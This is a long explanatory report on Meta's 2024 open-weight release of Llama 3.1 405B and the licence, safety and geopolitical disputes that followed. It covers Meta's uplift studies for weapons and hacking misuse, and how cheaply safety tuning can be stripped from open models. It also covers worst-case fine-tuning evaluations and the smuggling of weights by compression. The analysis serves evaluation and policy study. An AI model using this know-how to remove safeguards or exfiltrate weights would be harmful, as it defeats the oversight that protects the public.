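# Meta's open-weight release of Llama 3.1 405B and the dispute that followed, 2024 to 2026

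## The July 2024 release and Zuckerberg's case for open models

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on 23 July 2024 along with two smaller Llama 3.1 models. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download it and run it without sending data to the company. In an essay published the same day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that AI released this way would be safer than closed AI and better for the United States. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Some critics objected to the term "frontier-level", and others to "open source".

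People downloaded the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their best models closed, so outsiders could use them only through the developer's service or a partner's. TIME reported that this let the companies protect their intellectual property, monitor how people used the models and bar bad actors. Meta gave up most of that control when it put the files online.

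Developers usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data so that it behaves differently. A hospital might fine-tune one on clinical notes. Developers can also use a strong model for distillation, in which they collect its answers to many questions and train another, usually smaller, model on them. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* gives the early Llama-based models Alpaca and Vicuna as examples, both of which were trained on text from larger GPT models. IBM also says that many closed developers allowed fine-tuning only case by case, only on older or smaller models, or not at all.

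Meta had been moving toward open release for a year and a half. It announced the first Llama in February 2023, and Tech Monitor reported that the model had leaked online by March. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and two smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024. None of these was a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best at the time.

### Size, compute and hardware

The 405 in the name counts parameters, in billions; a parameter is a single weight. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical paper on the family. The parameter and token counts nearly fix the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction,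 and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

By Meta's published figure, training Llama 3.1 405B took almost fifty times as much compute as training the largest Llama 2 model. To choose the model's size, Meta's engineers trained many small models on compute budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, noted which size did best at each budget, and extrapolated to the budget they had for the full model. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters. The design was conventional, and Meta attributed the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and greater scale.

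The parameter count also explains why few people could run the model themselves. In Meta's standard 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB. A server with eight H100s, at 80 GB of memory each, has 640 GB, so the full model needs two such servers. Meta also supplied an 8-bit version, which stores most of the weights in one byte each. Meta left some layers at 16 bits to protect quality, so this version takes more than 405 GB, but it fits on one server.

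A server like that was still far beyond a hobbyist's reach, and Meta admitted in its announcement that the 405B model was "challenging" for the average developer. More than 25 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business, offered services for the new models from the first day. Many users would reach the model through a paid service, much as they reached GPT-4, but they could choose between sellers and move to their own machines if they had them.

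### How close to the frontier

Meta's paper compares 405B with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest closed models of that summer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (no worked examples given) | exam questions in many fields | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
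| GPQA | graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | short programming problems | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Nexus | calling software tools | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

Across all sixteen tests, 405B beat GPT-4o on nine and trailed it on seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scores on fifteen of them, and 405B beat it on eight, trailed it on six and tied it on one. These totals are close to even, but some of the wins mean little. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all three models scored between 96 and 97. Scores on GPQA had much more room to differ, and 405B was eight points behind Claude there.

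Meta also asked people to compare pairs of answers to each of about 7,000 prompts. Meta reported that 405B performed on par with an earlier version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude, trailing Claude on coding and reasoning. The paper describes 405B as "close to matching the state-of-the-art", which is more modest than the wording in the announcement.

Early users were similarly divided. The developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, put the model in the "GPT-4+ class" based on its benchmarks. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, tried it on his own recent prompts, found its answers as good as those from the other frontier models, and called it "the real deal". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected his readers' reactions in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, was less impressed. "You can call it frontier if you squint", he wrote, but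 for practical purposes he placed it behind both GPT-4o and Claude. He complained that Meta had picked an odd set of tests and left Google's Gemini models out of its long-document comparison. One of his correspondents was surprised by how little it improved on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Llama 3.1 405B was "frontier-level," as Meta called it, in the sense of being in the same class as the leading models, though not equal to them. Nobody seriously disputed that it was the best open-weight model available that week.

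### The licence, and the words "open source"

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and pass on the model free of charge, with conditions that ordinary open-source software does not carry:

- **Uses.** An attached policy bans a long list of them. Weapons development, malware and disinformation are on it, and so are all military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery.
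- **Very large companies.** A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) had spotted this clause in the Llama 2 licence and read it as a way to lock out rivals.
- **Lawsuits.** Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property loses the licence.
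- **Training other models.** The Llama 3 licence had forbidden the use of Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, laid the two texts side by side and showed that Meta had deleted the ban. Developers may now train on the outputs, but if they distribute the resulting model its name must begin with "Llama".

Deleting the ban probably mattered most, because it made distillation from a near-frontier model legal. Zvi expected this to be the main practical effect of the release, since people who only wanted a chatbot had better options. He described the model's purpose as helping "those behind in AI build AIs". Meta can terminate a licence if someone breaks the restrictions, but it cannot delete the files from their server. Zvi saw no reason to think the terms would stop anyone, especially abroad.

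The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects Meta's label because of conditions like these. Its definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against groups of users or fields of use, and Meta's licence does both. After the release of Llama 2, the organisation wrote in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the charge against Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and cited the Free Software Foundation's finding that the 3.1 licence denies the most basic software freedom, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

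Critics also complained that Meta published only the rough mix of its training text (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, the rest code and languages other than English) and not the text itself. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative adopted a definition of open-source AI, and The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Llama did not meet it. In *Case-in-Point*, a contributor to the organisation's forum wrote that Meta would have to release its training and data-processing code, explain where the data came from, and change the licence. Other developers had disclosed more. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community* contrasts Llama with OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute's head, Ali Farhadi, said of the Llama models that "we cherish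 them" but that they are not open. Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, accused Zuckerberg of "bullying the industry".

Meta told outsiders a great deal about how it built the model. Ball quotes a specialist's guess that the technical paper alone had moved open AI development forward by three to nine months. The dispute over the "open source" label matters to more than purists because Zuckerberg based much of his essay on the record of open-source software.

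### Linux, Apple and Meta's interest

Zuckerberg began with the early days of high-performance computing, when, he wrote, each big technology company built its own closed version of the operating system Unix. Developers later took up Linux because it was cheap and anyone could read and modify its code, and over time it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions. He expected AI to develop "in a similar way".

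The comparison with Linux is weakest on how Linux improved. Outside developers rewrote its source code and sent back their changes. Fine-tuning lets them adapt Llama, but it cannot turn Llama 2 into Llama 3.1. A new generation requires a new training run, with a data set that Meta has not released and thousands of chips that almost nobody else has. The large improvements therefore have to come from Meta, and a developer who builds on Llama to avoid depending on OpenAI still depends on Meta for the next version and its terms.

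Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the technology's dangers, raised another objection. *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024), in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes him telling Wired that open source works well for operating systems, but that people cannot scrutinise an AI model in the same way. A programmer can find a fault by reading a line of Linux, but can learn almost nothing by reading a model's 405 billion numbers. This weakens the analogy with Linux more than the case for release. As Ball noted in Hyperdimensional, researchers could now study a frontier model with full access to its internals, which closed developers did not give most of them.

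Zuckerberg said Meta released the model partly because he did not want Meta's future products to depend on another gatekeeper like Apple, which controls what the company's apps may do on an iPhone. He complained of "the way they tax developers, the arbitrary rules they apply". Zvi had little sympathy, since he thought Apple had mainly been blocking attempts by Meta to collect data that Apple protects or to avoid Apple's fees. Zuckerberg also suggested that closed developers had a commercial reason to warn about open models, because their business is selling access to their own.

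Zuckerberg did not mention that a free model undercuts OpenAI's core business while leaving Meta's advertising income alone, as Casey Newton observed in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. Ball calls this "commoditizing your complements," meaning that a company drives down the price of something its own products need so that the profit lies in the products. Doubters in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) said that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field.

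Ball answers that a policy can be good for both Meta and the world, which is surely right, but self-interest affects how long the policy will last. Zvi read Zuckerberg's essay as a pledge to keep releasing weights, however capable the models became, until somebody stopped Meta. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

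### The safety argument

Zuckerberg divided the possible harms of AI into unintentional and intentional ones. He wrote that unintentional harm covers most of what people worry about, from the influence of chatbots on billions of users to "the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". He thought open models were "significantly safer" in this respect because many people can examine them, and said open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason.

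Open weights do let anyone test a model, publish the faults they find and share a fine-tuned version that corrects them. But the argument that this scrutiny makes models safer assumes that the people who run the model want the correction. Someone who runs a faulty Linux server installs the fix because the fault mostly hurts them. Zvi argued that AI is different because the person running the system may gain from a risk that falls on others. He also thought Zuckerberg's two categories of harm left out great harm that results when everyone follows their own incentives, without malice or mistakes. Scrutiny after release also doesn't help when a failure is too sudden for anyone to report in time, as in many of the catastrophic scenarios.

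Zuckerberg proposed judging the risk of intentional harm by whether Llama would help a wrongdoer more than a search engine would, since it had learned from information already on the internet. Meta's tests of this, and whether they could have detected a danger, became a separate subject of dispute. Newton thought the baseline was reasonable for the models of 2024 but much less so for models that can plan and act.

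In the next and most contested step of the essay, Zuckerberg distinguished small bad actors from states with large resources. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions will be able to "check bad actors with less compute" because they will have far more computing power to run the models on. He said Meta already protects its social networks this way.

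Critics disputed this on several grounds. Zvi replied that Meta can hold off spammers because its tools are better than theirs, and that giving both sides the same model removes that advantage. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that extra computing power does not help where attack is easier than defence. A virus, he said, "can spread and kill in days", while getting a treatment to people can take years. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama for their own ends, and countries with weak institutions to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

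Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for spam and fraud on a platform whose owner watches it closely. It is no reason to expect the same protection where no such defender exists, or where one successful attack is enough to do the damage. Closed models can also be misused, but their developers can cut off an abuser, which Meta cannot do when the weights are on someone else's machine.

Hinton predicted, in remarks CJR quotes, that "cyber criminals everywhere will be delighted". Some later evidence supports him. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises work by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys. The firms reported that criminals used openly downloadable models, including Llama, for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. The entry concerns Llama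 models in general, not 405B specifically. Zvi had doubted that spammers would bother with 405B, given its running costs and how little the extra quality would be worth to them.

States with large resources were the other half of the problem, and Zuckerberg's example was China, which he thought would steal closed models anyway.

The two sides disagreed less about this model than their language suggests. Zvi thought the release was fine in itself and probably good for the world, national security aside. He reported that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had been looking forward to it but had warned that such a release would eventually be irresponsible. Zvi was alarmed that Zuckerberg had named no level of capability at which Meta would stop releasing weights, and that nobody can recall them once they are out.

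Ball drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that safety advocates who had proposed restrictions on less capable open models were "looking, frankly, a bit silly" now that this one was online without disaster. That is a fair criticism of those proposals, but not of people like Zvi, who had already judged GPT-4-class models safe. Ball traced the disagreement to different expectations about AI. He and Zuckerberg pictured it as a new layer of computing, spread through countless products as networking and graphics are, while many in the safety community expected development to lead to a single overwhelming superintelligence. If the first view is right, a free model adds competition, but if the second is right, each release puts a dangerous technology within reach of more people. Ball did not claim to know which was correct.

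### The forecasts

Zuckerberg also wrote that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, while Llama 3 was already competitive with the most advanced models and ahead in some areas. He expected future Llama models to "become the most advanced in the industry" from 2025. He argued that openness would make the world "more prosperous and safer", and that confining American developers to closed models "increases the chance that we don't lead at all".

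Zuckerberg went further in an interview with Rowan Cheung that Zvi summarised. He said that open source would become the standard in AI, with Llama as the standard model, and that July 2024 was the turning point. He also said that Meta's assistant, Meta AI, was on track to be the most used in the world by the end of the year. He admitted that he had previously expected AI to go the way of Linux and had been wrong about the timing. Zvi credited him for the admission and predicted that he would prove wrong again.

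## Meta's safety tests and the dispute over what they showed

Zuckerberg had proposed comparing Llama with a search engine, and Meta had tested the model in roughly that way before releasing it. Meta was trying to measure what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. It ran two uplift studies with human participants, one on planning chemical and biological attacks and one on hacking, along with several automated tests. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published on the day of the release, Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either field. The dispute that followed was more about whether these tests would have revealed a danger than about whether 405B was dangerous.

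### Planning a chemical or biological attack

In the first study, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Low-skill teams had no formal training, and moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams could use only the internet, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and look things up in hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

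The plans covered acquiring, producing, weaponizing and delivering the agent. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements in rounds after seeing one another's, and Meta combined the results into one score per plan. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "no significant uplift", either overall or when Meta's researchers separated the results by model (405B and the 70-billion-parameter model) or by scenario (chemical and biological). Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons.

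The design had merits. Participants had good tools and most of a working day, and the experts judged whole plans instead of answers to quiz questions. But Meta published almost none of the results. It gave no scores and did not say how many teams took part. It mentioned a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, but did not say what size it had chosen. So a reader cannot tell whether the two groups did about equally well, or whether the Llama teams did noticeably better but there were too few teams to rule out luck.

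Meta also did not say whether the model in this study had undergone safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests. If it had, some teams may have spent their six hours with a model that refused to help.

### The hacking study

Meta disclosed much more about the second study. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experienced in attacking computer systems, and half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and 405B. The researchers divided a break-in into four phases: scanning the machine, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control.

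The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. On phases they reached both times, they were about nine minutes faster on average with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. The novices' p-value was 0.34, which means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The experts' p-value was 0.75.

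These results are weak evidence either way. The novices finished only about one phase each per hour, so the whole 22% comes from seven extra phases among 31 people whose skills varied widely. A standard formula gives a sense of how large an effect the study could have picked up. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, a comparison of this kind needs about

completed phases ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

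where ln is the natural logarithm and r is the rate at which people complete phases with the model, divided by the rate without it. The novices completed 71 phases in all, which gives an r of about 1.9. The model would have had to nearly double their speed for the study to detect it reliably, and confirming a 22% increase would have taken around 800 completed phases. The formula treats the phases as independent, which they were not, so these figures are rough. But Wan and colleagues also acknowledged that they could detect only large effects.

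Another problem was that everyone worked the first hour without the model and the second with it. Half the participants started on one machine and half on the other, which evened out any difference in difficulty between the machines but not the effect of the order. People may have learned something in the first hour that helped them in the second, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. But some sessions may have run into participants' next meetings, and one person let the model finish its long answers for the benefit of the observers, both of which would make the model look less helpful. The researchers could have separated most of these effects from the model's own by giving half the participants the model in the first hour instead.

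The practice machines were also easy, mostly rated in the bottom three of the hosting site's ten difficulty levels, so the results may not carry over to harder targets. The paper's main text calls the uplift "negligible", but the appendix correctly says that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or bias produced the novices' gain.

Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. One experienced participant was pleased to find the AI "as bad as I am" at the task. Participants' opinions of the model, however, barely correlated with how much time they had saved.

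### Automated attacks, phishing and Llama Guard

Meta also tested whether the model could attack a network by itself. The model issued a command on one machine, read the result and chose the next command, for a hundred rounds. The target was a Windows server with known weaknesses, and the model had a short list of leaked passwords, one of which was genuine. In 23 runs, 405B was good at finding open ports and network services, but all its attempts to exploit a vulnerability failed. Both 405B and GPT-4 Turbo managed some intermediate steps, such as moving data around the network.

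Wan and colleagues ran these trials with a plain prompt, without fine-tuning the model or building more complex software around it, and acknowledged that a determined attacker might do better. They cited Naptime, a Google project that had raised models' scores by up to twenty times on an earlier version of Meta's benchmark by giving them better tools and a way to work in steps. The bare model's failure is therefore only modest reassurance. In a separate test on toy programs, 405B was the best of the models at exploiting flaws and beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Meta did not consider this a breakthrough, because real software is far larger and more complex.

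The last of these tests concerned spear phishing, in which an attacker tricks a particular person with personalised messages. Meta had Llama write messages to persuade a victim, played by another language model, to install malware or give away secrets. A judge model scored 250 conversations for each model tested, and four people graded a sample of ten on a five-point scale. Their average scores were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for 405B and 1.53 for Mixtral, an open-weight model. Meta concluded that 405B could help criminals run moderately convincing campaigns, but would not help them more than models they could already get.

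Meta acknowledged that a simulated victim may not behave like a person. Zvi also found it odd that the judge model rated 24% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the much larger 405B's. The judge was itself the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and he wondered whether that was the reason.

Meta recommended Llama Guard 3, which it released at the same time, to companies worried about misuse of the models they host. This is a small Llama model fine-tuned to check users' requests and the main model's answers for 14 kinds of harmful content. In Meta's tests it reduced the number of answers that broke the rules by 65% on average, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. When it filtered both requests and answers in English, violations fell by 86% and mistaken refusals doubled. A company offering Llama to the public has good reason to install Llama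 Guard, but it runs as a separate program alongside 405B, so someone who has downloaded the weights for a harmful purpose can leave it out.

### The objection about safety tuning

Safety tuning is part of the weights, so a downloader cannot simply leave it out, but they can remove it. Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy complained in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta seemed to have tested only the safest version of the model. The center, an American advocacy group that wanted the government to license the most powerful models, pointed out that researchers had already stripped the safety tuning from a Llama 2 model for $200. Zvi quotes Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade, who wrote that his group could do the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in minutes for 50 cents. Ladish did not expect stripping 405B to cost much. Meta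 had also published a base version of 405B, from before the fine-tuning, which had no safety tuning to remove.

If anyone can get the model without its safety tuning, testers should use that version. Developers call it a helpful-only model and use it to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The center wrote that Meta had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Zvi argued that "you must test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist", so he wanted testers to also have the improvements that outsiders would later add.

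The principle is sound, but the critics were partly wrong about what Meta had done. Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama in the phishing test to avoid confusing the model's ability with its willingness. In the hacking study and the autonomous attacks, they used an "unmoderated" 405B but did not define the term, which could mean a model without safety tuning or just one without a filter such as Llama Guard. The Center for AI Policy had relied on Meta's main technical paper, which mentions none of this. The center's complaint still holds for the chemical and biological study, where Meta has given no sign that it tested a model without safety tuning.

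Joshua Saxe, who co-wrote the cybersecurity paper, replied to Ladish that Meta had shown its work by publishing the paper and its testing tools. Publishing them was a good answer to a charge of secrecy, and it let outsiders rerun the automated tests on a modified Llama. But it did not address Ladish's main worry, that Meta could never undo the release. Ladish said that attackers had so far mostly used GPT-4 because it was the better model. He thought 405B might be the first open-weight model they would prefer, since it was nearly as good as GPT-4 and they could fine-tune it for anything.

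Zvi thought 405B was more than 99% likely to be safe enough for all practical purposes, but he based this on experience with other GPT-4-class models and did not think Meta's tests had demonstrated it. He wrote that if Meta kept releasing stronger models, one would eventually be dangerous, and tests like these would very likely miss it. His reading of the evidence is the most convincing, because the test results are consistent with either a harmless model or one that gave novices a fair amount of help.

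### How testing changed

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta promised to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and in February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post announcing it, still called open release "essential" to American leadership. But the framework set out when Meta would hold a model back, which Zuckerberg's essay had not done.

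In the framework, Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels of risk, based on whether they would help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack:

- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift towards such a scenario. Meta does not release it, and limits access to a core research team.
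- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift. Meta may release it.

The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, welcomed the "refreshing concession" that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covered only deliberate misuse and ignored the risks from AI agents. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the bar for cyber risks was very high. Meta's list of outcomes included a fully automated break-in at a large company that followed the best security practices. Meta also put no number on "significant uplift", because it thought the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to do so. Senior managers would make the final judgement. "Significant" here means large enough to matter, whereas in the hacking study it meant unlikely to be due to chance. A small study can easily miss an effect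 that is large enough to matter.

OpenAI ran a test much closer to the one the critics wanted before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cited the Llama 3 paper as an example of developers studying only the version they released. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, imitating an attacker with expert staff and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing.

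In biology the difference was sometimes very large. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' estimated score. In hacking the extra training made little difference, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks. Llama may not behave in the same way, but these results suggest that safety tuning matters most in biology, where Meta did not say whether it had removed that tuning.

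The altered gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology it was slightly ahead of the best open-weight models on some tests and level with them on others. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues listed several limits, including a small set of training data and fairly simple tools. They had not altered the rival open models in the same way, so they had underestimated their capabilities. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a high risk.

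OpenAI relied on benchmarks and, unlike Meta, did not study how much its model would help novices. A study of novices using a worst-case model would be more informative than either company's tests.

Meta has since adopted much of what its critics asked for. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document, says that the company typically assesses models before adding safety measures. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will first train the model further in the dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta also promises a report on each frontier release describing its methods, its effort and the access it gave outside testers. It has added loss of control to its list of risks, which partly addresses the complaint about agents.

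Under the new framework, Meta rates a model's hacking risk as moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that does better must face harder tests. Meta will release a high-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate, and for open weights, it assumes that attackers can retrain the model. Few safeguards could meet that condition while safety tuning is so easy to remove, so a high-risk model would probably have to stay closed. Meta wrote these rules itself, and its executives assign the risk level and approve the release.

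### Recorded harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that tests like Meta's measure what a model can do, while the risk also depends on whether criminals would bother to use it and how much damage they would do. Their main example was phishing. Language models can write convincing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because writing the emails was never the hard part.

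Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three leading closed models 100 realistic technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them because the questions did not mention any malicious purpose. Their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. The refusals of closed models therefore gave less protection against everyday hacking questions than the argument over safety tuning might suggest. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger from this kind of help as moderate, but said they might be more concerned about an open-weight model without safety training that scored much higher.

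Neither their paper nor the OECD's entry on the criminal use of Llama models links a serious harm specifically to 405B. That fits Zvi's prediction that nothing especially bad would come of the release, but it isn't strong evidence that the release caused no serious harm, because Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected that developers would find some attacks harder to detect as open models caught up with closed ones.

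## Access for China and Washington's first answers, July 2024 to May 2025

Zuckerberg argued in his essay that closing American companies' models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China. He wrote that adversaries were good at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies were far from being able to prevent it. He expected that closing models would leave the best ones with a few large companies and hostile governments, while start-ups and universities went without.

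Zvi granted the point about security, which he called "woefully inadequate" at the leading labs, but he thought the remedy was to lock them down. He wrote that "Zuckerberg's defeatism here is total." He quoted Arthur Breitman, a software entrepreneur, who noted that China had not managed to steal or copy several important military technologies, such as the design of nuclear submarine propellers. Zvi also thought Zuckerberg had not followed his own argument through, because if nobody can keep a model secret, then anyone who builds a dangerous one also arms their enemies and should stop before building it.

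Lennart Heim, who studies AI and computing power, thought the release of 405B was beneficial but rejected this argument for it. He wrote that a thief keeps stolen technology hidden to exploit it, while a public release spreads the knowledge worldwide, including to people who could never have stolen it. He also thought companies could protect weights more easily than code or research ideas, because the files are so large. He recommended a report on securing weights by his colleagues at RAND, a research institute.

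The 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a large thumb drive, so file size is little help against an employee who can plug one in. It helps more against a thief working over a network. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 810 × 8 = 6,480 seconds, or nearly two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about a week, and someone may notice. This defence has since weakened somewhat. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress weights to make them significantly easier to smuggle out.

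Heim's distinction between theft and release holds regardless of how secure the labs are. Theft gives the model to one government, which has to keep it secret, while publication gives it to every Chinese company and university at once, along with a technical paper explaining how Meta made it. Zuckerberg's argument works only if theft is nearly certain and would help China almost as much as publication. He gave reasons to believe the first condition but not the second.

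Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published his own essay on AI and American power the same month. Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared the two essays in the newsletter ChinaTalk and found that Altman favoured more control and regulation.

### What Chinese military researchers did with Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Six researchers from three institutions had described the tool in a paper that June, according to the report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned the model for military dialogue, so that it could process intelligence and answer questions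 for people making operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

The model cannot have been 405B, which came out a month after the paper. Reuters named it as Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but that was the date of the first Llama. Llama 2 followed in July, as Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported at the time. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* has only "Llama-13B", which fits either generation. Whichever it was, it had 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as 405B. If it was Llama 2, which Meta trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, its training compute was roughly

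6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 270 times less than 405B's.

The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it amounted to much, because the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, while large models learn from trillions of tokens. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning on a small data set can change a model's behaviour considerably. The weakness of the model they started from is a better reason for doubt.

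Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned company that the United States has linked to the military, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing". Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, called the ChatBIT work the first substantial evidence that Chinese military experts were systematically trying to exploit open models, especially Meta's.

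Chinese military researchers experimented with Llama and published the results. Neither they nor Reuters showed that the army had deployed anything built on Llama or that the researchers had used 405B, though published papers reveal little about secret work.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy did ban military use, but the ban hindered American agencies and contractors more, because they were likely to obey it.

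On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta lifted the restriction for American defence and national security agencies and the firms that work for them. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, announced the change in a post. Fortune (2024) reported that Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta had probably planned the announcement before the Reuters story, since work of that kind takes more than three days to arrange, although the timing made it look like a response to ChatBIT. According to Fortune, Clegg's post was mainly an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one.

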